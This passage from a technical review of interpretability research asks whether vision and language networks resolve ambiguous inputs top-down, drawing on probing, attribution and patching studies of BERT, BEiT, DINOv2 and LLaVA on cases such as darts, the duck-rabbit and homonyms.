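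where $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if unit $j$ is the chosen unit $c$ and 0 otherwise. In *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), which applies the method to a network that reads DNA, the resulting map shows which bases feed a chosen unit on its way to a particular output. For an image that a network labels "dog", conditioning on the fur channel shows where the fur is and how much it added to the score.

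If we condition on the word units in the revising network and start from the letter's representation, the trace assigns 2.30 to the T, 2.30 to the E and nothing to the ink. The sum, 4.60, is also how far the log-odds for H would fall if we set the word units to a neutral value. The two match because the toy network is linear in log-odds. In a real network, the rule divides up a score without changing anything in the network, so the result still needs to be confirmed by an intervention.

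The border study gives some reason to prefer these explanations. Participants who saw them with example images for each concept recognised the border's influence 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled it out 72.6% of the time, better than with any of the other four methods.

Achtibat and colleagues also trace relevance from one concept to another. In a VGG-16 network that recognised a bee-eater, a channel for "animal on branch" drew its relevance from channels in the layers below for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. Such graphs explain a whole by its parts. To show top-down resolution, a graph would have to trace the relevance of a feature for a part, such as the branch, back to an earlier feature for the whole scene. VGG-16 is poorly suited to this search because it has no skip connections to carry information about the branch past the layers that recognise the scene.

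Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, used the method to study context. For each concept, they computed a context score, the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object. To check these scores, they disturbed the background and measured how much the concept's relevance changed. Across four networks, the correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.55 to 0.80.

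In YOLOv6, an object detector, channels for features of dogs contributed to detecting frisbees. When the dog was edited out of one picture, the network no longer found the frisbee. Setting the dog channels to zero lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in pictures with both a frisbee and a dog, and made no significant difference in pictures without a dog. Removing channels for people affected the detection of surfboards more than removing channels for surfboards affected the detection of people. In the training images, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard.

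This is good evidence that a representation of one object can affect the network's answer about another. A frisbee seen from the side is a thin ellipse, so the dog may well help resolve a real ambiguity. But the trace starts at the frisbee score, and the 6% drop is also measured there, so neither shows whether the dog channels changed how the network represents the ellipse or added to the score afterwards, which would be late selection.

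Dreyer and colleagues also found that a channel for wavy texture responds to blankets on beds, birds' feathers and water around boats, even though surroundings such as a bed or a boat would show which of these a wavy patch is. Other channels in the same layer may distinguish the three, so the network could still have identified the texture by that layer.

### Sparse features in every layer of a vision transformer

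Concept relevance propagation works best if each channel represents one thing. Single neurons in vision transformers often respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to tell which neurons represent the whole. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) addresses this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers trained them on the residual stream at every layer of three vision transformers (one trained on labelled images, plus CLIP and DINOv2), then examined about 6,600 features by hand.

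In the early layers, features mostly responded to patterns within a single patch, such as a colour or an L-shaped corner. One corner feature didn't respond at all when the corner fell across two patches. Later layers had more features for parts of objects and whole objects. One in layer 5 (counting from 0) responded to the foreheads of many different animals.

To link features across layers, the study estimates how much an earlier feature $u$ affects an output score $m$ through one later feature $d$:

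$$I(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \; \nabla_u d \; (u - u')$$

where $u'$ is the feature's median value over the dataset. The links that matter most form a circuit. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit consisted mainly of features for green up to layer 5, round shapes in layer 6, round fruit in layer 8, and Granny Smiths in layer 9. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the chosen features reproduced 94% of the class score in the transformer trained on labels, 85% in DINOv2 and 82% in CLIP. Randomly chosen features reproduced 27 to 30%.

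With a list of readable features at every layer, a researcher could decide what counts as high-level before testing anything. In the formula, $m$ can also be the activation of another feature instead of a class score, so a researcher could start from the representation of a part. The study did this for a curve-detecting feature and found a circuit that ran from contrast to lines to curves, again from simple to complex.

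But to keep its circuits small enough to read, the study averages each feature over all patches and skips the attention modules. The circuits therefore show that a round-fruit feature leads to a Granny Smith feature, but not whether either one changed the vector of a single ambiguous patch, which is what we would most need to see. Following every patch separately would be possible in principle, but with hundreds of patches per image, the circuits would be much harder to interpret.

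### A dart with its notch masked

Arnold and Gröbner (2026) come closest to tracing how a vision transformer settles an ambiguous part of an image, in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*. They generated 10,000 images of darts, four-sided shapes with a notch in one side, at random positions, sizes, orientations and angles. They masked the patches covering the notch and had the network predict what belongs there. A black prediction makes the notch part of the figure, turning the dart into a triangle, while a white prediction makes it background. People tend to see convex shapes, which have no notches, as figures.

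The network was BEiT, a vision transformer trained to fill in masked patches by choosing from a fixed list of visual tokens, each standing for a typical patch. This makes direct logit attribution easy to apply, because the output is a choice among discrete options, as it is in a language model. For attention head $h$ in layer $l$, the score is

$$A_{l,h} = (o_{l,h}^{\top} W)[T_{\text{figure}}] - (o_{l,h}^{\top} W)[T_{\text{ground}}]$$

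where $W$ turns the residual stream into a score for each token, and $T_{\text{figure}}$ and $T_{\text{ground}}$ are the tokens for black and white patches. A positive score favours the triangle and a negative one favours the dart.

BEiT usually filled in the notch. Arnold and Gröbner applied the same measure to the whole residual stream at each layer. The median stayed close to zero until the last layer, where it became clearly positive. The values also varied much more in that layer, so the strength of the final choice differed a lot from dart to dart.

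Most attention heads in the early layers had almost no effect in either direction. The exception was L0H9, head 9 in the first layer, which consistently favoured the triangle by a small amount. Heads in later layers pushed in both directions. L9H6, in the tenth layer, stood out as favouring the dart, but the heads together favoured the triangle.

Arnold and Gröbner then multiplied the output of L0H9 by 0.3 and compared BEiT's predicted probabilities with those for an ideal triangle and an ideal dart. The predictions had been closer to the triangle at full strength, but this reduction moved them closer to the dart. The example reconstructions changed from a solid triangle to a shape with a notch. Arnold and Gröbner conclude that the preference for convex shapes starts early as a weak bias and doesn't arise only in the final readout.

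### Which account the darts support

I'd be wrong to call L0H9 a high-level influence in the sense used here, and its position in the network shows why.

Attention in the first layer can only read vectors that hold the contents and positions of single patches, so no vector describes a dart or a triangle yet. L0H9 therefore adds only a weighted combination of other patches' low-level information to a masked patch, which is bottom-up context pooling. Arnold and Gröbner call convexity a global prior, and the head's weights may well reflect what BEiT learned about shapes in training, but learned weights alone don't represent this particular shape.

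The head's bias towards black may come from copying the shade of nearby patches rather than from a preference for convex shapes, since the black dart borders the notch on two sides. Masking an area just outside the straight edge of a black triangle would help to separate these explanations, because a preference for convex shapes would favour white there, while copying would still favour black.

The late jump in the residual stream could reflect late selection, where the network resolves the notch only at the end, or an earlier selection stored in a different format from the output. If a middle layer represented "part of the figure" in a direction that doesn't affect the token scores, and the last layer then translated it, the middle layer's attribution would be zero even though the network had already resolved the notch.

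There is some evidence for this possibility. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes to tell figure from ground in 25 vision transformers, including two sizes of BEiT. The probes worked best on the middle layers in most of the models, which shows that a network can represent figure and ground well before its last layer. The probes read visible patches in complete pictures, so they don't show when BEiT interprets a masked notch.

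The jump is also hard to reconcile with Arnold and Gröbner's finding that neither the attention modules nor the multilayer perceptrons have a notable direct effect in any layer. Since the stream is the sum of what these modules add, a jump in the stream should show up in at least one of them. One possible explanation is that they plot medians over many darts, and medians don't add up the way the values for a single dart do.

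Scaling L0H9 shows that the head affects the completion, and is stronger evidence than the attribution scores because it changes the network and measures the result. How the head does this is less certain. Its direct effect is small, so either the choice was nearly balanced and a small effect was enough to change it, or most of the head's influence passes through later layers. Those later layers could include a representation of the triangle that acts on the masked patches, which would be top-down resolution. Scaling the head while holding the later components fixed would test this.

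Arnold and Gröbner scaled several heads by factors from −2 to 2 but report the result only for L0H9. Without the other results, we can't tell how much of the shift is specific to this head, since weakening any highly active first-layer head might disturb the completion. They also don't report how many darts were completed differently. They acknowledge that the study covers a single architecture and uses only synthetic shapes.

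The task is also limited as a test of local ambiguity, because a masked patch contains no evidence at all. It is like covering a smudged letter completely and asking which letter belongs there. The experiment can show how the network uses context to fill in a missing patch, but not whether context changes how it represents a visible but ambiguous one.

### Whether one head is typical

Other networks that fill in missing patches don't seem to depend so much on a single component. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied masked autoencoders, which predict the missing pixels directly. They masked one segment of a broken contour, kept its two neighbours fixed and rotated five segments that were further away. The predicted segment changed, and in their examples it was often weaker or more blurred, so the network was using more than the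 adjacent segments. This result is still consistent with pooling, because distant segments are as low-level as near ones.

Li and colleagues then ranked the 128 attention heads in the part of the network that reconstructs the image, and switched off the highest-ranked ones. Misaligning the contour raised the reconstruction error from 0.056 to 0.082. Switching off the top head produced about 17% of that increase, and switching off the top 32 produced 96%. The ranking also depended on the task. The 16 most important heads for continuing a contour did not overlap with the 16 most important for placing the edges of a Kanizsa square, an illusory square that people see between four notched discs.

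Attention heads may not be necessary for this kind of organisation. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) found that a convolutional masked autoencoder, which has none, also separates figure from ground in its activations. L0H9 may therefore be specific to BEiT, and perhaps to shapes like these darts.

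## Probing studies that read the interpretation layer by layer

Direct logit attribution detects a choice only once the network has put it in the format of the output, and BEiT may have resolved the notch long before that. Probes don't need the choice to be in that format, because researchers train a separate probe for each layer. Probes can therefore track how the network interprets an ambiguous part through every layer.

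### How a probe works

To build a probe for letters, a researcher runs labelled images through a trained network, keeps its weights fixed, and records the vector $h^{(\ell)}$ at the letter's position after layer $\ell$. The simplest probe turns this vector into a probability for each letter $y$:

$$p_\ell(y \mid h^{(\ell)}) = \text{softmax}(W_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)_y$$

The softmax makes the scores positive and scales them to sum to one. Training adjusts only $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. The researcher then tests the probe on new images, repeats the procedure for every layer, and plots the results as a curve.

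For the smudge in T_E, the revising network would give H probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.97 in its three layers. A probe for the word would give THE a probability of 0.99 in the second layer. The reading of the letter changes one layer after the word becomes readable, as we would expect if the network revises a low-level reading after forming a high-level one.

A pooling network can produce nearly the same curve. If it adds the evidence from the T in one layer and the evidence from the E in the next, the log-odds for H rise from −1.10 to 1.20 to 3.50, and the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.77 to 0.97. A probe could already decode THE from the outer letters, so the decoded letter again changes after the word becomes readable.

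**The probe may also do the disambiguation itself.** If the vector at the smudge holds the stroke evidence (−1.10) and the word evidence (+4.60) separately, and the network never combines them, a linear probe trained to name the correct letter in ambiguous cases will still learn to add them and will give H a probability of 0.97. To prevent this, a researcher can train the probe only on clear letters in meaningless strings, where the neighbours provide no evidence about a letter's identity, and then apply it to the smudge.

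### Eight linguistic tasks in BERT

The best-known claim that a trained network revises low-level readings comes from a study of language. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, probed BERT for the kinds of information that older language software computed in separate steps. BERT processes a whole sentence at once, so the vector for a word can include information from the words on both sides. The probes covered eight tasks:

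- part of speech, such as noun or verb
- constituents, the types of phrase in the sentence
- dependencies, the grammatical links between pairs of words
- entities, such as people, places and organisations
- semantic roles, or who did what to whom
- coreference, whether two expressions refer to the same thing
- semantic proto-roles, finer properties of a participant, such as whether it acted deliberately
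- relations between two things, such as cause and effect

Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so it could use information from the rest of the sentence only if BERT had already added it to those vectors.

The probes were cumulative, meaning that the probe for layer $\ell$ read a learned weighted average of all layers up to $\ell$. Layer 0 contains the vectors before BERT has added any context. With $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ as the improvement in score from adding layer $\ell$, the expected layer of a task is

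$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

For example, if a score rises from 60 at layer 0 to 80 with layer 1 and 90 with layer 2, then stays there, the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 10) / 30, or 1.33. Examples that the probe gets right at layer 0 don't count.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney and colleagues found the same general order in the 12-layer version, and also when they gave a probe access to every layer and checked which ones it weighted most. Relations and proto-roles had no clear location, because their probes weighted all the layers almost equally.

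On average, the low-level information becomes readable first. Individual readings could still be revised later, so Tenney and colleagues also followed single sentences through the 12-layer model. Most labels never changed in an interesting way (89% of parts of speech were already correct at layer 0), so they filtered for ambiguous cases. They averaged each candidate label's probability over all layers, kept the cases where no label averaged above 0.7, and looked at sentences with more than one such case. The published examples, a selection from these sentences, show that readings can change between layers, but not how often this happens in ordinary text.

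One sentence is about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs". In the early layers, the entity probe labels Toronto as a place. The role probe then labels Toronto as the thing being smoked, and the entity label later changes to an organisation, the team. Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT can use high-level information to disambiguate low-level decisions.

In the other main example, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes initially label "today" as a common noun and a date that says when something happened. Later they label "china today" as a proper noun, then as an organisation (the broadcaster), and finally as the agent of "blacked out". The part of speech changes before the entity type and the semantic role, so this revision still runs from low level to high. An example in the appendix is closer to the Toronto case, because the entity probe identifies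 another "today" as the name of a television programme by layer 4, before the phrase type and part of speech change.

The Toronto sentence also contains "playoffs", "hits" and "stolen bases". BERT can pass information from these words directly to the vector for "toronto", and they suggest a team whatever Toronto's semantic role is. Changing the sentence to "he smoked in toronto during the playoffs" would keep the baseball vocabulary but make Toronto a place. If the label still changed to a team, the vocabulary would be the more likely cause. If it didn't, BERT would be using the grammar, though possibly only through the neighbouring word "in".

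The design of the probes also leaves a gap in the evidence. Tenney and colleagues trained the entity probes on words in ordinary sentences, so the probes could have learned to combine separate clues themselves, as in the letter example. Each layer also has its own classifier, which reads that layer and all earlier ones, so the prediction can change from one layer to the next even if BERT has not changed the information it stored earlier.

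Tenney and colleagues didn't intervene on any activation, and they acknowledge that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't tell us how the network uses it. Showing that the role changed the entity type would require a mediation test on the representation of the role.

### Objections to the order of the layers

Slobodkin and colleagues confirmed the measurements of Tenney and colleagues but rejected their interpretation. They produced 196 rankings of seven tasks by changing the mix of text lengths. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as they included examples that spanned more text.

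They corrected for this by treating length as a mediator. For tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$, they calculated

$$\sum_c \left(\bar{E}_\Delta[t_2, c] - \bar{E}_\Delta[t_1, c]\right) P(c \mid t_1)$$

where $c$ is a range of lengths. This gives both tasks the same distribution of lengths. For one pair of tasks, the correction made the difference in expected layer more than 50 times larger, a change of 1.24 layers. For another pair, it reduced the difference by 86%, or 0.73 layers.

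Distance might also explain the order in the Toronto sentence. The main evidence for the role is "smoked", which is right next to "toronto", while the baseball vocabulary starts three words later. If BERT tends to need more layers to use more distant words, the role would become readable before the team even if neither influenced the other.

In 2022, Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the BERT results and argued that the evidence for a pipeline-like division between layers is inconclusive, and that depth alone poorly explains how BERT organises linguistic information.

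### Word meaning in later language models

Ambiguous words are a closer match to the smudged letter, because the same word can mean different things in different contexts. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed such words through three language models. They measured the cosine distance between the vectors for the same word in two sentences, rather than training probes. This distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

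| Distance between the two uses of a word | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (mean) | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

These figures are for homonyms, words with unrelated meanings. The vectors differed most in the middle layers and became more similar again later. The next-word predictions that Scott and colleagues calculated from each layer kept diverging and differed most in the late layers.

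These models read from left to right, so their vector for a word can't reflect the words that come after it. In one pair of sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", the model reaches "bank" before it has seen "river" or "deposit". Any difference between the two vectors must come from "The" as opposed to "I need to go to the", and those words give much less information about the meaning. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models settle a word's meaning in the middle layers, which would count against late selection.

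Scott and colleagues ran a control with reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the median distance between matching words was 0.223, compared with 0.546 for the homonyms, so word order alone doesn't explain the result. However, the reordered sentences use the same words, unlike the sentences with homonyms. A better control would place a word with only one meaning in two unrelated sentences.

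Scott and colleagues also copied the vector for the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other. They counted how many of the ten most likely next words matched those for the source sentence. In GPT-2, the overlap for homonyms was 34% for early layers, 77 to 79% for middle layers and 96 to 97% for late layers.

The same problem affects this experiment. One sample pair is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The sentences are identical up to and including "bank", so the two vectors for "bank" are identical too, and swapping them can't change anything. In pairs that do differ before the ambiguous word, the high overlap in late layers may be close to automatic. If the prediction comes from the same position as the swap, swapping the vector after the last layer replaces all the information the prediction depends on, whether or not that information relates to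 word meaning.

*Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring activations at the end of the sentence, after the model has read all the context. It uses invented words that each stand for several existing words. When an invented word had unrelated meanings, adding a synonym for one of them moved the middle-layer activations towards that meaning. When an invented word had one broad meaning, the activations stayed unspecific. However, activations at the end of a sentence may represent the sentence's overall meaning rather than a revised reading of the ambiguous word.

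Researchers can intervene on a network to test whether it uses the information about meaning that they find in it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identified neurons in GPT-2 whose activity depended on which meaning a word had. For "bank", the test was whether the model favoured continuations such as "loan" and "account" or "river" and "shore". Switching off these neurons lowered accuracy at distinguishing meanings by 8 percentage points, while switching off neurons that didn't distinguish meanings lowered it by less than 1. GPT-2 therefore uses the first group of neurons to distinguish meanings. The result doesn't show what determined their activity, which could have been a nearby word or a representation of the whole sentence.

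*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looks for that source in Pythia, a family of language models. In two of the smaller models, it searches for attention heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that disambiguates it, for example from "lamb" to "marinated", then tests those heads by switching them off. Such a head would be pooling if it only brought in the fact that the earlier word is "marinated". But if the position of "marinated" already held the information that the sentence is about cooking, added by earlier layers, the head could be carrying something higher-level. To tell which, we'd need to know what the head carries as well as where it reads from.

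### Patches that belong to the same object

In vision, the most developed probing work tests whether a network represents which image patches belong to the same object, a grouping that psychologists call object binding. Binding can help resolve ambiguity because a brown patch that could be fur or bark is easier to interpret once the network has linked it to a patch that shows an ear.

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes on pairs of patch vectors $x$ and $y$ from the same photograph. Their best probe was

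$$p(\text{same object} \mid x, y) = \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $W$ is a learned symmetric matrix. Multiplying the vectors allows the probe to compare them. If a feature is +1 in all patches of one object and −1 in all patches of another, the product is +1 for a pair from the same object and −1 for a mixed pair. A linear probe, which only adds a score for each patch, can't separate these cases with a single threshold, because the sum is 0 for mixed pairs and either 2 or −2 for matching ones.

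On DINOv2-Large, this probe reached 90.2% accuracy. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%, because most pairs of patches come from different objects. A classifier that used only the distance between the two patch vectors scored 77.2%. Li and colleagues found that assigning each patch to an object or a category first and then comparing the assignments worked less well than comparing the vectors directly.

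| Network | Best accuracy | Gain over always answering "different" | Depth of best layer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 14.1 points | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 14.9 points | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 points | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 16.2 points | 0.77 |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 84.2% | 11.6 points | 0.39 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 10.3 points | 0.65 |
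| Masked autoencoder | 76.3% | 3.7 points | 0.13 |

The masked autoencoder's poor result is a useful control. The network was about the same size as DINOv2-Large, and the researchers matched the patches and used the same kind of probe, so the probe can't be creating the signal from just any set of visual features. But a weak signal doesn't mean that a network ignores context. Li, Lin and colleagues found in 2026 that masked autoencoders use distant segments of a broken contour when they fill in a missing one.

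Li, Salehi and colleagues tested DINOv2-Large on an image they made of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The early layers grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as the red patches of the cars and the boat. The middle layers grouped the patches of each individual object, and the later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together. If the network had used the category "car" to work out which patches belonged together, we'd expect the categories to appear before the individual objects, but a single made-up image is weak evidence for any order.

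Li, Salehi and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the signal. In the middle layers, the probe's scores correlated with the next layer's attention weights, but only at 0.16 and 0.20 in the two cases they show. The larger correlation accounts for about 4% of the variance. At layer 18, they then took the part of each vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches. They retrained the final classifier before measuring the effect on pixel labelling. The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true regions.

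| Change at layer 18 | Labelling categories | Separating individual objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% |
| Shuffled for half the patches | 41.0% | 31.4% |
| Shuffled for all patches | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| Moved halfway to the true object's average | 44.9% | 36.4% |
| Replaced by the true object's average | 43.6% | 37.0% |

Shuffling also raised the loss that DINOv2 was trained to minimise, from 0.618 to 0.675. The network therefore seems to depend on something in this part of the vectors, but not necessarily on the information about objects. Shuffling gives each patch a component from elsewhere in the image, which could do damage whatever that component encodes. Shuffling an equally large component in random directions would show how much of the drop is specific to the same-object signal. The gain from inserting the true averages is also hard to interpret, because those averages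 come from human-drawn outlines and give the classifier information that the network may not have had. Li, Salehi and colleagues write that they haven't established a causal link between object binding and performance on these tasks.

### Objects or neighbourhoods

Two patches of the same object are usually close together in the image, so a probe could score well by linking nearby patches. A threshold on the distance between the patches' vectors doesn't control for this, because it doesn't account for how far apart the patches are in the image.

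Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, directly measured how the probability that a probe assigns to "same object" changes with the distance between patches. The study is an October 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, who discloses using AI assistants for drafting, code and help with the analysis. He trained similar probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, then examined only the same-object pairs, grouped by object size. In DINOv3-Large, a successor to DINOv2, the probability for objects of 64 or more patches was 0.74 for patches less than three apart, 0.60 at six to ten, and 0.50 at 22 to 32. For objects of 8 to 16 patches, it fell from 0.74 to 0.57 over the shorter distances that fit inside them.

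Singal describes the decline by

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

where $d$ is the distance in patches, $\lambda$ sets how quickly the signal fades, and $c$ is a floor that doesn't depend on distance. On COCO, another collection of labelled photographs, the DINOv3 signal had a $\lambda$ of about 5.5 patches and a floor of about 0.43. CLIP gave similar values (7.6 and 0.42). In a masked autoencoder, the probe could barely tell same-object pairs from different-object pairs, so there was no signal to fade.

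Singal acknowledges that some fading is unsurprising because nearby patches tend to have similar features. He puts more weight on the floor and on how the probe treats separate objects of the same category. At the layer where the effect was largest, the probe was 12 to 13 points less accurate at telling apart patches from different objects when the objects were of the same category, such as two chairs. A classifier based on cosine similarity showed a gap of only 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. The probe therefore picks up something beyond overall similarity, but part of what it picks up is information about categories rather than individual objects.

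The floor is harder to interpret. To show that the network links distant parts of an object, a floor of 0.43 must be clearly higher than the probability for patches of different objects at the same distance. The floor also depends on the layer. In DINOv2, it falls from 0.53 about a quarter of the way through the network to almost zero at the end, while $\lambda$ rises from 7.1 to 15.7. When a curve fades slowly, the fit can't easily distinguish a long decay from a floor.

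Singal's results also differ from those of Li, Salehi and colleagues on the depth at which DINOv2 merges objects of the same category. Singal found that this tendency was strongest halfway through the network, at 13.5 points, and fell to 4.0 in the last layer. Li, Salehi and colleagues found that it grew towards the end of the network, but only in the one image with the red cars. Singal used many photographs but tested only four layers, so neither study establishes at what depth DINOv2 groups objects by category.

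A signal that fades with distance fits better with links between neighbouring patches than with a mark applied to the whole object. If DINOv2 identified a dog as a whole and then marked every patch of it as belonging to that dog, we'd expect the mark to be about as clear at the tail as at the ear. As a simple model of the links, suppose two patches are connected only if every link in the chain between them holds. If each link holds with probability 0.83, two patches at distance $d$ are connected with probability $0.83^d$, which decays exponentially with a $\lambda$ of about 5.5. This doesn't show that the network works this way. Singal lists the limited range of attention, the encoding of position and the shapes of objects in the training data as possible causes of the fading, and his measurements don't distinguish between them.

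*I Walk the Line* (2026) tests whether continuity between patches matters in addition to similarity and distance. The objects in its images were identical in shape, colour and texture, so the probe couldn't tell them apart by appearance. In one control, the researchers rotated a patch so that its edges no longer lined up with those of its neighbours. In another, they shuffled an object's patches among the positions it occupied. The probe regularly did better on intact objects than on scrambled ones, and its performance rose from the early to the middle layers.

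So the signal doesn't depend only on patches being similar and close. But the contour-tracing networks that van Bergen and Kriegeskorte discuss show that continuity doesn't require a representation of the whole object. The results on both continuity and distance are compatible with bottom-up pooling of this kind.

A learned matrix such as $W$ may also find a relation that the network never computes. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) therefore looks for the same-object signal in the queries, keys and values that the attention heads already use, and compares them without training a probe. A signal in the queries and keys could affect which patches read from each other, so finding one there would bring us closer to knowing whether the network uses it, but not to knowing where it came from.

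Top-down resolution and pooling differ in where the evidence comes from, and a probe can't recover that from a single vector. If the residual stream contains +4.60 in favour of H, a word unit could have added all of it, or the neighbouring letters could have added 2.30 each. A layer-by-layer curve can at most show the layer at which the evidence appeared.

These vision studies also don't measure how the network interprets an ambiguous patch. To measure this, researchers could train a probe to tell fur from bark on clear patches, then apply it to the same ambiguous patch in two different scenes. If the probe's output changed between scenes, a mediation test could show whether the network's representation of the scene caused the change.

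## Intervention studies on vision-language models shown ambiguous images

Two studies from 2026 come close to such a mediation test, but use a verbal cue instead of the scene. Takatsuki et al. and Agate gave ambiguous pictures to LLaVA, a family of open vision-language models, then changed activations inside the models and measured the effect on their answers. LLaVA's architecture limits what a verbal cue can affect, and some of the results follow from that limit.

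### What a verbal cue can reach in LLaVA

LLaVA joins CLIP's vision transformer to a language model. A small network called the projector converts CLIP's 576 patch vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted vectors, called image tokens, in one sequence with the words of the prompt. It then treats the image tokens as if they were text (*Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, 2025).

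CLIP finishes before the language model processes any of the prompt, so a cue such as "It's Easter" can't change what CLIP encodes about a duck-rabbit. But the language model goes on updating the image tokens in each of its own layers (32 in the 7-billion-parameter versions), and a cue could act on them there. Whether it can depends on the order of the prompt. Like most language models, LLaVA's has a causal mask, so no position can read a later one. If the image fills positions 1 to $m$ and the cue comes later, then for every image token $i \le m$ and every layer $\ell$,

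$$h_i^{(\ell)}(\text{image}, \text{cue}) = h_i^{(\ell)}(\text{image}, \text{no cue})$$

This is true whatever the model has learned. If $L$ in the mediation formulas is a readout of an image token, the cue has no effect on $L$, so there is nothing to divide into direct and indirect parts.

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, measured how the order of question and image affects another model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared its image tokens in each order with those for the same image shown alone. With the question after the image, the average cosine similarity was 0.91, and they attribute the remaining difference to the fixed instructions that open every prompt. With the question first, the average was 0.86, and it fell to 0.62 for the most affected patches.

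Takatsuki and colleagues added their cues to the end of the question but don't state whether the image came before it. It very probably did, because Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, count LLaVA among the models that require the image first. When Abhinandan and colleagues put the question before the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" to every question on all three of their benchmarks.

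When the image comes first, a cue can still influence the answer in two ways. It can change the queries of later text tokens so that they collect more evidence for one animal than for the other. This could amount to top-down resolution if the text positions built up a new, settled representation of the ambiguous part, as the third layer of the revising network does for the letter. The cue can also act directly on the final token, where the model chooses its next word, and favour one word there, which is late selection.

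### Activation patching

Activation patching is the usual way to find out where such information travels. It is the same operation as swapping the word units in the toy networks, repeated at different layers and positions.

Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, used it to study prompt order. On a benchmark called MMStar, InternVL2-8B answered 61.6% of questions correctly with the image first and 35.5% with the question first. They copied the final token's activation at layer $L$ from the image-first run (IF) into the question-first run (QF):

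$$h_{\text{QF}}^{(L)} \leftarrow h_{\text{IF}}^{(L)}$$

The model had answered 487 questions correctly only when the image came first. The researchers then counted how many of these it answered correctly in the question-first run after the copy. Copying before layer 17 corrected few answers. The number corrected rose sharply around layers 18 to 20, then levelled off.

High success in late layers is close to automatic, as in Scott and colleagues' swaps of ambiguous words, so the layer where success starts to rise is more informative. Before layer 17, the final token didn't hold the information that would make the answer correct.

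### Evidence for both animals

Takatsuki and colleagues studied five LLaVA models that share one type of CLIP encoder. They asked each model to list every animal in the picture, started its answer with "I see a", and measured the probabilities of the next token. The pictures were the published duck-rabbit and their 50 generated versions of it. Of the generated versions, 44 had a usable tipping point for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model they examined most closely.

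Changes to the image had strong effects. All five models favoured the duck in the upright drawing, but a slight rotation made the rabbit dominant. A red circle near the duck's beak or the rabbit's mouth made the models more likely to report that animal. These locations are similar to where people look when they see each animal.

With a spelling cue such as "It starts with 'd'", the cued animal had a probability of 0.23 to 0.43 on ambiguous images and 0.03 to 0.05 on control pictures of only the other animal. When the picture showed only a rabbit, the "d" cue still lowered the probability of rabbit answers, and most of that probability went to other animals whose names start with d, such as deer, dog and donkey. We would expect this if the cue restricts the choice of words and the image determines which of the remaining words are likely.

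Takatsuki and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the image tokens contained. This method applies the model's output weights to an activation from an earlier layer, which shows the words that the activation would favour if the model stopped there. Some patches of the duck-rabbit decoded to "bird" and others to the start of "rabbit". When they set the patches for one animal to zero, the probability of that animal in the answer dropped almost to zero. The answer therefore depends on those patches, though zeroing the same number of other patches would show how specific the effect is.

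When they rotated the image or moved the red circle, the balance between bird patches and rabbit patches roughly followed the balance between the two answers. But they counted a patch as "bird" if that word reached a probability of 0.1 in any layer, so the count can't show whether a patch changes from one animal to the other between layers. We would look for such changes if a representation of the whole image were revising its parts.

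Direct logit attribution gives better evidence on timing. The scores for "bird" and "rabbit" both rose from about layer 20 and competed until the output. In layers 20 to 26, attention contributed strongly to both scores, mostly from image tokens. If the image tokens had already represented only a duck, attention to them should have added little to the "rabbit" score.

### The path of the cue

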